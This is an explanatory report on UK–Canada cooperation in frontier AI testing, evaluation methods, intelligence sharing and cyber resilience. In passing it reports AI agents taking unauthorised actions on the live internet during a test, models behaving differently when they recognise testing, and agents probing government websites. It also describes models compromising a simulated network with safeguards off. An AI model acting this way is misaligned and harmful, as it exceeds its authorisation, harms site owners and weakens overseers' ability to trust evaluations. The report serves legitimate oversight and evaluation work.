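Developers give this access voluntarily. No British or Canadian law requires them to submit a frontier model for testing, and the MPs' November report confirmed that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI.

In March 2025, a British minister who was asked about giving the institute regulatory powers pointed to the government's ambition to legislate on the most powerful AI systems (Parallel Parliament). But in October, when asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Under that approach, a medicines regulator would examine an AI system that recommends treatments, but nobody would have a duty to examine the general-purpose model underneath it.

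Pressure for a law grew in the autumn of 2026, after safety researchers resigned from AI companies and news organisations reported that AI agents had attacked government websites in several countries, including Canada. Narayan resisted at first, telling an event at the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this claim to John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating it. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but this is not the same as a ban. Copyright law also does not address whether a model is dangerous.

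He had already taken a more open position in writing. On 23 September Narayan (2026) assured Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 12 October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government is considering whether to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it, for example so that organisations report serious AI incidents and near misses.

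That bill mainly covers the places where AI could do damage. It tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital would have to prepare for an AI-assisted attack, but the AI's developer would not have to show the UK institute anything. In his statement on 30 November, Burnham called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies, but he asked companies to cooperate and did not announce a law requiring them to.

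Canada is no closer to requiring access. Its previous attempt at a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. When reporters asked Solomon in September 2026 whether Canada was leading on AI safety, he pointed to domestic legislation that included proposed rules for chatbots. Such rules could protect chatbot users but would not by themselves give the Canadian institute a right to examine the underlying model before it goes on sale.

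### Can voluntary testing protect the public?

In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former British Defence Secretary Des Browne argues that the UK's AI Security Institute could not defend the public if someone developed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in every field, because it only does research and evaluates models on a voluntary basis. He wants the UK to ban such systems at home and then build a coalition of states to ban them everywhere.

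The MPs made a narrower case that does not depend on superintelligence. They wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The last problem is the most serious. If the institute concludes that a model would help an untrained person produce a dangerous pathogen and the developer disagrees, the developer can release the model the next day, and the government has no power designed to stop it. The MPs listed ten gaps in all, including no legal right to model access, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt a release.

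Ministers have defended the voluntary approach as a good source of information. In January 2026 one told the Lords that working with developers through the institute gives the government "good insight into what is happening in development today" (Hansard's *Superintelligent AI*). This defence is sensible because a company that shows an unfinished model to a regulator, rather than a researcher, risks a penalty. Its lawyers would probably try to limit the regulator's access to what the law required, and a law written around today's models might not require the right things next year. The MPs partly agreed, since they wanted to protect the cooperation that had made the institute's "invaluable" work possible.

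These are stronger arguments against making the institute a regulator than against requiring access by law. Parliament could require developers to submit certain models for testing, give ministers or another body the power to halt a release, and leave the science to the institute. Some companies might share less freely once the law set a minimum. But voluntary access is least dependable when the public most needs it, because companies that expect a bad result or want to launch before a competitor have the strongest reason to skip the test. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens, because there is no public list of the models companies chose not to submit.

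A law would also have limits, because it could ensure that testers saw a model but not that their tests were good enough. A model that passes today's tests may still be dangerous in ways that nobody yet knows how to measure. On 29 November, the institute's directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

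### Dependence on American companies

Britain and Canada would also struggle to regulate the developers by law. The MPs noted that most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a company might respond by launching there late or not at all. Canada, with a smaller market, would have even less leverage. So the institute has to keep the goodwill of foreign companies while calls for regulation at home increase. Taylor (2026) described this as a delicate path in *The UK's AI Security Institute*.

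Goodwill from the companies may not be enough to secure access to their models. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Users in allied countries had no warning and did not regain access until the US lifted the controls on 1 July. A member of the House of Lords said that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act. The UK institute had tested both models before release, but British users still lost access. It is unclear whether the institute kept its own access during those weeks.

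The British government seems to have adjusted to this. When Narayan announced in October that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, the government said this followed work with leading developers "and the US Government". American officials may therefore now have some say in what British testers see, and might also have views on whether the results go to Canada.

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, who study cyber security and AI at the University of Surrey, recommend that allied governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. The university summarises their paper in *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). They also advise running frontier AI on local computers, where a foreign government would find it harder to switch off. They think it is almost impossible for the UK to compete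 directly with the US and China. Britain and Canada can promise each other cooperation, but a guarantee of access to American models would have to come from Washington.

Both countries are also investing in their own AI industries. Canada has Cohere, and the UK has committed £1.6 billion to domestic AI companies and hardware. "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas," Narayan said when the Treasury announced its October package. The package also included a new laboratory for detecting biological threats, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

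## Testing models together and exchanging staff

Coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges are the two parts of the October announcement that the governments promised only to explore. The institutes already have some experience of testing models together, because both belong to an international network that has published three joint exercises.

The network grew out of a declaration backed by ten countries and the European Union at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, one day after the UK and Canada announced their own partnership. The UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) included "the exchange or joint creation of evaluations" among their aims. The members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes that November. They renamed it in late 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to *Efforts to share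 best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a release from the UK's DSIT.

It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

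### How a coordinated evaluation runs

If the two institutes want to know whether a new model could help someone commit fraud, they first have to agree on what they mean by that. One team may want to know the most help a skilled criminal could get from the model, while the other wants to know how it responds to an ordinary user. Each question needs a different test, and if officials agree only to study "fraud", they may not notice the difference until they have two sets of results they cannot compare. In a piece for the network, France's institute advises evaluators to ask at the start which results would change anyone's next decision.

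The teams then choose tasks and a way to score them. Public benchmarks, ready-made sets of test questions, save a lot of work. But a model may have seen the questions during training, or they may be so easy that every leading model gets nearly full marks. A program can score a sum, but a person or another AI model has to judge whether a forged bank letter would convince anyone. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's guide for outside evaluators, recommends checking AI judges against human graders on a sample of answers. Evaluators should always apply the same scoring rules to the results they compare, but they may word the instructions differently for each model to see it at its best.

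The institutes also need to set aside some questions for the final test. Testers usually reword instructions and adjust settings to bring out what a model can do, a process called elicitation. If they do this using the same questions that produce the reported score, the score will be higher even though the model is no more capable. The network considers this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and suggests reserving 20–30% of the questions as a starting point.

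A model's name does not identify it precisely enough for joint testing. Developers keep training their models and save successive versions, called checkpoints. After the AI Security Institute had published results for Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint, which became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. Two institutes that tested "Mythos Preview" a few weeks apart could therefore have tested different checkpoints. Even the same version can perform worse on one company's servers than on another's, for example if the first company has compressed it to save money. The teams therefore have to record the version, the server, the tools the model may use, its time or text limit and whether its safeguards are on. They also need the developer's permission to test a model that is not yet public, and the Canadian institute may not get it.

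Each team now runs the tests separately. Small trial runs help to catch faults in the test environment before they spoil the full set. Some failures are harder to spot because the model appears to have succeeded. It may have found the answers in a leftover file or searched for them online. A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Occasionally an agent, an AI system that plans and carries out actions by itself, does something the testers did not authorise. The AI Security Institute reported such an incident in an exercise of 122 runs with seven models.

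After testing, the teams have to work out whether their results differ by more than chance and, if so, why. They can do this only if both kept full logs of the model's inputs and actions, because an average score would not show, for example, that a broken tool caused half of one team's failures.

The last step is a report, and the institutes may disagree about how much to publish. The Canadian institute has argued for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, while withholding details such as datasets on chemical or biological weapons. That seems sensible, but readers then have to trust the institutes on the parts that matter most for security. Testers from a second government can see the withheld material, so they are one of the few available checks.

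### The network's three joint exercises

The first exercise, in November 2024, was a pilot led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested one model with two pieces of evaluation software, the UK institute's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes wrote that members documented their methods so they could discuss how differences in method affected the results. Canada belonged to the network, but the pilot report does not describe what members other than the three leads did.

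Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second joint testing exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025)). It measured how well models follow safety rules in ten languages. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Canada as a participant.

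The third and largest exercise tested agents. The network published it in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. The organisers did not name the models because they were more interested in learning how to test agents than in ranking models.

Singapore's strand used two models as agents and two others as judges, in English and eight other languages. The agents worked with simulated tools. Some tasks asked the agent to do something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but easy to mishandle. For example, an agent might have to post several messages from a file, and a safe agent would leave out the one that contained a password.

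The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* says the dataset has about 1,500 tasks, which overstates its variety. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes datasets totalling 158 English tasks, 79 for each risk, which the participants translated into the other languages. Using the same tasks in every language is a good way to compare languages but covers only a limited range of situations.

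The agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English, slightly more than in the other languages overall. The best result in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other. In the earlier exercise, which used conversations, the highest pass rates were around 99%. The drop is large enough to take seriously, but it does not measure exactly how much riskier agents are than chatbots, because the two exercises used different models and subjects.

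Under Seah and colleagues' rules, an agent could fail a task by doing harm, by refusing a harmless request or, on some tasks, by being unable to use its tools. The pass rate therefore reflects both safety and competence. The participants recognised this problem and had human graders also record other things, such as whether an agent's actions matched its stated reasoning.

The AI judges were not good enough to replace those graders. One judge's pass-or-fail verdicts differed from people's in 23% of cases and the other's in 28%, and the judges were more lenient for most languages. If one institute relied on an AI judge and another on trained staff, they could report quite different pass rates for identical behaviour.

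In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two public benchmarks. They all started with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), and then each varied different settings. This is a useful approach for the UK and Canada because it splits the work while keeping a shared starting point.

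Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, although a more capable model might have benefited more. Increasing the randomness of the output made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. Faults in the test environment were a bigger concern, and the models ran into them on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The models could still have solved those tasks another way, but the faults may have made them look less capable than they were.

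Canadian staff translated tasks, graded answers and helped to analyse the records of the cybersecurity tests, but they do not seem to have run any models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined the roles of all ten members and found that only Canada and Kenya had no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

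The gap in the records may not reflect a lack of ability. Adan and colleagues point out that reports may describe the leading institutes' work more fully, and that Canada may have chosen to specialise. Still, running a model teaches testers how a result can go wrong. The study recommends that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the model and lead at least one part. By that standard, a UK–Canada evaluation in which the Canadians only graded British output would add little to what the two countries have already done.

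### When two institutes get different results

If testers in Ottawa and London gave the same model the same task, it might succeed in 4 of 10 runs in Ottawa and 7 of 10 in London. Ten runs at each site are too few to conclude from the London results that the model is almost twice as capable as the Ottawa results suggest, because a difference of this size could arise by chance.

Statisticians express this uncertainty as an interval around the measured rate. The Wilson interval works well for small numbers of runs. For a success rate p in n runs, its centre is

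(p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

and it extends on either side by

z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If testers used this method many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. For Ottawa, p is 0.4 and n is 10, so the centre is about 43% and the interval extends 26 percentage points each way.

| Runs in each city | Successes in Ottawa and London | 95% interval, Ottawa | 95% interval, London | 95% interval for London's lead |
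|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 and 7 | 17–69% | 40–89% | −12 to +60 points |
| 100 | 40 and 70 | 31–50% | 60–78% | +16 to +42 points |

With ten runs each, the two intervals overlap widely, and the true success rate could even be higher in Ottawa. If the model's true success rate were 50% in both cities, the teams' results would still differ by at least three successes about 26% of the time. With a hundred runs each, chance would no longer plausibly explain the same difference in percentages.

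The last column is the most reliable guide. The intervals for two results can overlap slightly even when the results really differ, so testers should calculate an interval for the difference itself.

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed one of the UK institute's simulated networks in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. The 95% confidence intervals for these success rates are about 31–83% and 11–60%, so those runs alone are weak evidence that the model had improved. The newer checkpoint also completed a second network that no earlier model had completed, which makes a real improvement more likely.

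More runs cost more money, but testers do not have to repeat every task equally often. The AI Security Institute has released a tool that keeps testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If a faulty server ruins ten runs, the testers have seen one problem, not ten failures of the model. Runs on the same task also tend to resemble each other. The testers used a statistical model that allowed for this kind of grouping in the network's cybersecurity exercise.

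Now suppose the teams have done a hundred runs each and the gap is real. They compare their settings and find that London gave the model six hours per run, while Ottawa stopped it after two. London's logs show that 30 of its 70 successes came after two hours, which leaves 40 within the first two, the same as Ottawa. The two results are therefore consistent. The model succeeds 40% of the time within two hours and 70% within six, and a defender would want to know both figures.

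The recount is good evidence but not proof, because a model told it has two hours may plan its work differently. Ottawa should repeat the test with a six-hour limit. If the model succeeds close to 70 times, the time limit explains the gap. If it succeeds only 45 times, the teams need to look for another cause, perhaps a program for checking its own work that the model had in London but not in Ottawa.

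The two teams could also exchange their complete setups. If Ottawa then scores higher using London's setup, the cause is in the tools or settings. If London still scores higher, the teams have probably failed to record a difference, such as the model version or how their graders treat doubtful cases.

### The December 2026 test of a simulated company network

The UK institute's latest cyber test shows that a score has to be reported with a lot of other information. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Such a network, called a cyber range, lets testers measure, without putting a real company at risk, whether a model can carry out a whole attack.

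The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute's earlier test networks had one. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months on Zero Energy and built it with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

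GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026)). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, which suggests that the network was hard enough to separate one generation of models from the next. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that his team had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

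Even 12 successes in 12 runs leave some uncertainty, with a Wilson interval of about 76–100%. That interval applies only to repeated attempts on this network and doesn't show how often the model would get into a different one. The score also depends on how an institute counts the interrupted run. Counting it as a failure would give GPT-6 Astra 11 of 12, or 92%. Two institutes working together should agree on a rule for such cases before they start.

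The conditions matter at least as much as the arithmetic:

| Condition | In the December test of GPT-6.2 Astra | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Pre-release, tested 10–13 November | The public version may differ |
| Safeguards | Cyber safeguards off | Users of the public version face restrictions |
| Defenders | No security team watching | A real team might notice and stop an intruder |
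| Starting point | A setup error gave the model a head start | The task may have been easier than planned |
| Human help | None | The result measures what the model can do alone |
| Typical effort | Median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success | A shorter limit could lower the score |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the result shows a large jump in ability, but does not show that anyone could use the public version to break into a real company. That is a fair reading, because the test was run with safeguards off and so measured the model's skill without OpenAI's restrictions.

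The setup error is harder to assess. It weakens the claim that the models beat the network as its designers intended, and repeating the test without the error would show how much. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the error alone did not make the task easy.

The UK institute reported perfect scores for the two successful models, but an institute with a 24-hour limit on each run would have reported a clear winner. GPT-6 Astra's median success took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The limit would have turned at least six of that model's eleven successes into failures, while at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs would still have succeeded.

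This would be a good test for Canada to repeat. Using the model would cost about $168 a run, or roughly $17,000 for a hundred runs, which would not be the main obstacle. The Canadian institute would also need the network, people who know how to operate it and OpenAI's permission to use a version without safeguards. An open model would be easier to start with, since both institutes could download identical copies.

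### What a secondment can transfer

Testers learn to judge whether a strange result is worth investigating, and when they have tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities, by working beside people who already have that judgement. They read the same logs and argue about how to interpret them. A Canadian tester could read the UK institute's report on Zero Energy in an afternoon, but learning how the British team makes these decisions would take much longer. NAAIMES recommends reading the logs because they reveal faults that average scores hide, but a written guide cannot anticipate every fault.

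Someone on secondment can also work with material that an institute would never publish, such as dangerous test questions. When that person goes home, the two teams share a colleague who knows how each works. If their results later disagree, a short phone call may resolve a problem that would otherwise take weeks of formal correspondence.

Both institutes could benefit from exchanging staff. A Canadian in London could learn how to test a model before release, and a British tester in Canada could work with the National Research Council or the university researchers who study rare failures. Postings in only one direction would still help, but most of the learning would happen at one institute.

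Security clearance is likely to be the first difficulty. Staff need background checks before they can see secret material, and the host government has to decide whether to accept the other country's checks. The UK and Canada, as Five Eyes members, should find this easier than most countries, although an official may still wait months for access to a building or computer system. University researchers, who provide much of Canada's expertise, may have no clearance at all. They could work on unclassified methods, but might miss discussions of the team's most serious findings.

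Companies also have secrets to protect. If a developer's agreement with the UK institute limits access to the institute's own staff, a visiting Canadian may count as an outsider even with the highest clearance. The developer could agree to add the visitor, but it might object to that person later advising a second government about an unreleased model. The institutes would have to agree in advance on what a returning tester may share at home. Skills and general methods should be safe to share, but results about a particular model may not be.

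A posting also takes a skilled person away from the home team. If a group of ten testers sends one abroad for six months, it loses a tenth of its staff for that time, possibly during an important release. AI companies are trying to hire the same people, so a manager might worry that the tester will not come back. These problems are worse for the smaller institute, which also has more to gain from sending someone.

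Shorter postings would avoid some of these problems. A tester could join the other institute for a single coordinated evaluation lasting a few weeks, preferably of an open model, which can be tested without a company's permission. The tester would see how the host handles real faults and then help to repeat the test at home. The 2024 partnership already promised measures to make exchanges easier, so completing one modest posting would be more useful than creating another general scheme.

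The Cabinet Office's October text does not name a model to test or a post to fill. The December cyber test does not appear to have come from the partnership, since the UK institute credits it to its own Cyber and Autonomous Systems team. When Adan and colleagues completed their study in November, the latest published exercise they could find from the wider network was the third, from July 2025.

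## Sharing sensitive information and lessons on resilience

The two governments promised in October to share more information about AI risks. Their institutes can discuss testing methods by ordinary email. A British finding about an unreleased model, or about a flaw in software that Canadian hospitals use, needs more protection, so the governments plan to share such findings through their existing intelligence links.

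### What the two countries may need to tell each other

In the text that the Cabinet Office published, the governments referred to "sensitive reporting" without defining it. It probably includes dangerous capabilities that testers discover, unpatched software flaws, incidents involving AI systems, and intelligence about people who misuse them.

Testers can publish general results about dangerous capabilities while withholding the details that would help an attacker. Some of those details, such as a workable plan for making a pathogen, may have to stay secret indefinitely because human vulnerability to disease can't be fixed with an update, as a software flaw can.

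Most of the need to keep a software flaw secret ends when a fix is available. Until then, a detailed description mainly helps attackers, but afterwards users need to hear about the flaw quickly. On 30 July, for example, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) listed the vulnerable versions of PHP, a programming language used by most websites, and encouraged people to update.

Information about incidents is harder to sort into public and confidential. The public can usually be told that an AI agent attacked a website, but the victim may first need time to fix the vulnerability, and the logs may contain personal data or a company's secrets. The UK institute published an account of its own accident, the cyber test in which AI agents took unauthorised actions. It found 19 instances on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. The software developer Willison (2026) was quoting from its technical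 paper by 5 August. The institute wrote that the agents' attempts had failed and that it knew of no real-world harm.

Agencies can also publish conclusions from intelligence while protecting their sources. In September the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, joined two other US agencies in accusing Chinese AI companies of "distilling" American models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The accusation could warn American developers without revealing to the Chinese companies how the agencies knew.

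### The Five Eyes

The Five Eyes partnership grew out of British and American codebreaking in the Second World War. The two countries made the cooperation permanent with a secret agreement in 1946. Canada joined within a few years, and Australia and New Zealand followed in 1956. The partnership originally covered signals intelligence, which agencies gather by intercepting communications. Its name comes from a marking that restricted documents to the "eyes" of readers from the five countries.

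Each country's agencies in the partnership decide what to send to the others over secure networks, and no headquarters collects everyone's secrets. The agencies routinely share a great deal, but a member can withhold something or send it to only one partner. The UK could therefore tell Canada about a finding without telling the United States, whose government opposes international control of AI.

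Cyber security became part of this work because the agencies that intercept foreign communications also protect their own governments' systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, or Cyber Centre, is part of GCHQ's Canadian counterpart, the Communications Security Establishment. The five countries' cyber agencies coordinate threat intelligence and issue joint guidance to companies, according to the legal blog Alston Privacy.

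Neither AI institute is part of one of these agencies. The most sensitive British findings may therefore go to the Cyber Centre, while some of the Canadians best able to interpret them work for the innovation department, the National Research Council or a university.

### How a finding could travel from London to Ottawa

For example, the UK institute might find that an unreleased model it is testing can take over a program that water companies in both countries use to control their pumps. There would be no patch, because nobody had reported the flaw before.

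The institute alerts the NCSC, and officials decide how to classify the finding. Britain has three levels (Official, Secret and Top Secret), and the choice depends on how much harm a leak could do. Officials might well divide this finding into parts. The model's general skill at attacking industrial software could be Official, with an extra "Sensitive" marking. The working attack could be Secret. If GCHQ had learned that a hostile state was looking for the same flaw, that part could be Top Secret. Dividing the finding takes effort, but it allows many more people to read the parts classified at lower levels.

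The institute's agreement with the company that supplied the model might allow it to brief British officials but not a foreign government. The institute could ask the company for permission, or it could describe the flaw to Canada without mentioning the model. Leaving out the model would be faster and enough to protect the pumps, but Canadian officials would not learn which model to worry about. Somebody also has to tell the maker of the pump software, which needs the details to write a patch but may have no staff with a security clearance.

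The NCSC then sends its report to the Cyber Centre. Canadian officials can read it if they have the right clearance and need it for their work. Canada uses the levels Confidential, Secret and Top Secret for information that could harm the country, and a separate "Protected" series for information that could harm a person or company. The two countries need to agree which of their levels correspond. Otherwise, a British document could get too little protection in Ottawa, or so much that hardly anyone there can use it.

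Under a rule known as originator control, the Cyber Centre needs the UK's permission before it can forward the report to the Canadian institute, a provincial government or a water company in Alberta. Countries would share far fewer secrets without this rule, because they would lose control of each one as soon as they sent it. But the rule can also prevent a warning from reaching the staff who run the water system.

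Intelligence agencies have a partial solution, the "tear line". The author adds a second version of the report that omits the source and method, and the recipient may pass that version on. In this case, it might contain only advice for water companies to disconnect the program from the internet until a patch arrives. The companies could follow that advice without knowing that an AI model had found the flaw.

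Each permission takes time. If the company, the officials who classify the finding and the NCSC staff who release it each needed one working day, a finding made on Friday would reach Ottawa on Wednesday. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) warned in June that frontier AI has in some cases cut the time defenders have to respond from days or weeks to hours. The UK and Canada could save time by agreeing beforehand which kinds of finding their staff may share immediately. They could also ask developers to agree to this when they first provide a model. The governments have not said whether they have done either.

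Anthropic gave Canada's cyber security agency access to its Mythos model, according to The Logic's *Anthropic gives Canada's national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model*. The Cyber Centre also takes part in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws. This gives Canada a source of information that does not depend on the UK, although the cyber agency has the access, not the AI institute.

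### The June 2026 warning

On 22 June 2026, the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies published a joint statement on AI and cyber risk. It has six signatories because the United States has two such agencies, the NSA's cyber directorate and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Richard Horne signed for the NCSC and Rajiv Gupta for the Cyber Centre.

They warned that frontier models would probably exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence within months rather than years. They wrote that AI makes it easier for less skilled people to attack and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use. They told company boards and senior executives, as well as technical staff, to assume that breaches will occur.

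The agencies asked organisations to do five things:

- connect fewer systems to the internet and limit unnecessary access
- install security updates faster
- deal with old systems that no longer receive updates
- restrict who can use critical systems, and check their identity properly
- rehearse the response to an attack, including how to contain it and recover

They also recommended using AI for defence, for example to find flaws earlier and notice unusual behaviour.

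The signatories acknowledged that none of the five actions was new. The advice is sound, but many organisations already knew it and had not managed to follow it. Organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting, according to research by Moody's that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. A hospital with two IT staff and a scanner that only works with old software needs money or people more than it needs another reminder, and the agencies offered neither in the statement. They also gave no figures and named no models, so readers had to take the forecast of "months" largely on trust.

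### An archive's website and the PHP flaws

Two cases from 2026 show how speed and secrecy matter. Neither government has linked them to the renewed partnership. The first happened before the renewal, and the second became public a week after it.

On 28 May and 9 June, AI agents tried to get into the website of Library and Archives Canada, according to Transluce, a San Francisco research lab that monitors AI activity. The agents were looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026) reports that 13 of the agents' 899 search queries contained code that probed the site for weaknesses. The Cyber Centre said it had no indication that anyone had compromised government systems.

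Transluce reported the attempts to the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first one. Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026) reports that the tactics resembled earlier activity Transluce had attributed to OpenAI's agents, but that Transluce was not confident enough to attribute these attempts to the company. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials.

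The four-month delay seems to have done little harm, because the attempts failed and the records were more than a century old. It would have mattered much more if the agents had succeeded against a tax office. It is unclear whether Canadian officials had noticed the queries before Transluce contacted them. Thirteen unusual requests are easy to miss on a busy website, and a partner that had already seen the same pattern elsewhere could have told the officials what to look for.

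The PHP case was more serious. Researchers had found the weaknesses in 2024 but could not work out how to exploit them, so nobody fixed them (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*). In 2026 the security firm Calif developed working attacks with help from OpenAI's models. The flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in (Tredger, 2026, *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*).

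The researchers reported this privately to the PHP Foundation, and the developers scheduled patches for 21 October. The day before, a user of the Hacker News forum published the flaws' identification numbers and the range of affected versions, but gave the wrong release date and exaggerated the severity score. Poireault (2026) noted in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that such details can still help attackers work out the rest.

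Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies saw attempted attacks before the patches came out. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Six days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government.

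In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The reported breaches suggest that the danger was real. The expected mass attacks did not come, but this may be because so many people patched or disconnected their sites in time, or because the flaws were hard to exploit, as the German authorities found. Officials could not know on 20 October whether the flaws would prove hard to exploit, and a day offline was a reasonable precaution for most websites.

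Secrecy gave the PHP developers time to prepare patches in 2026, and losing it a day early turned a routine update into an emergency, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). Secrecy had been less helpful in 2024. Only a small team of maintainers knew about the bug then, according to Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), so there was little chance that anyone would challenge the decision to leave it alone. The UK and Canada could therefore keep a shared list of flaws that seem harmless and recheck them whenever a much better AI model appears.

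### Domestic resilience

The governments also promised to share lessons on domestic resilience, which are much less secret than the sensitive information. In practice, resilience means patching systems quickly, keeping essential services such as water and hospitals running, responding well to incidents, and telling the public what is happening. Both countries do all of this, but the UK relies more on legal duties for essential services.

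| | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | The NCSC advises organisations and warns them of urgent updates | The Cyber Centre does the same; the federal government took some of its own sites offline in October |
| Essential services | Operators in sectors such as energy, health and water have legal security duties, which a bill would extend | Rules vary by sector, and the Cyber Centre advises operators |
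| Incident response | Those operators must report serious incidents within 72 hours; the bill would require a first report within 24 | Banks must report to their regulator within 24 hours; the Cyber Centre urges others to report quickly |
| Public information | The NCSC publishes alerts and guidance | The Cyber Centre publishes alerts and runs a threat notification system |

The two countries gave similar advice about PHP. NCSC's *Critical security issue affecting PHP* told organisations to find every system that used PHP, starting with those connected to the internet, and to watch them for attacks. It also gave the hour the patches were due so that staff could be ready. It advised organisations that could not update immediately to consider taking their systems offline.

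The Canadian government shut down some of its websites on the Cyber Centre's advice. Solomon announced the shutdown on 21 October and promised to restore the sites after patching. Some were still down the next day, when the office of the government's chief information officer said staff were applying updates (Morrison (2026), in *Some government websites still down in response to security risk*).

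The information given to the public was weaker. The Treasury Board had not yet answered when reporters asked which sites were down, according to The Canadian Press' *Some government websites taken down in response to security risk* (2026). Officials may have been too busy or reluctant to identify vulnerable systems, but a list would have given attackers little they couldn't learn by trying to visit the sites. It would also have helped people find out which services they could still use and where to find a phone number for the others.

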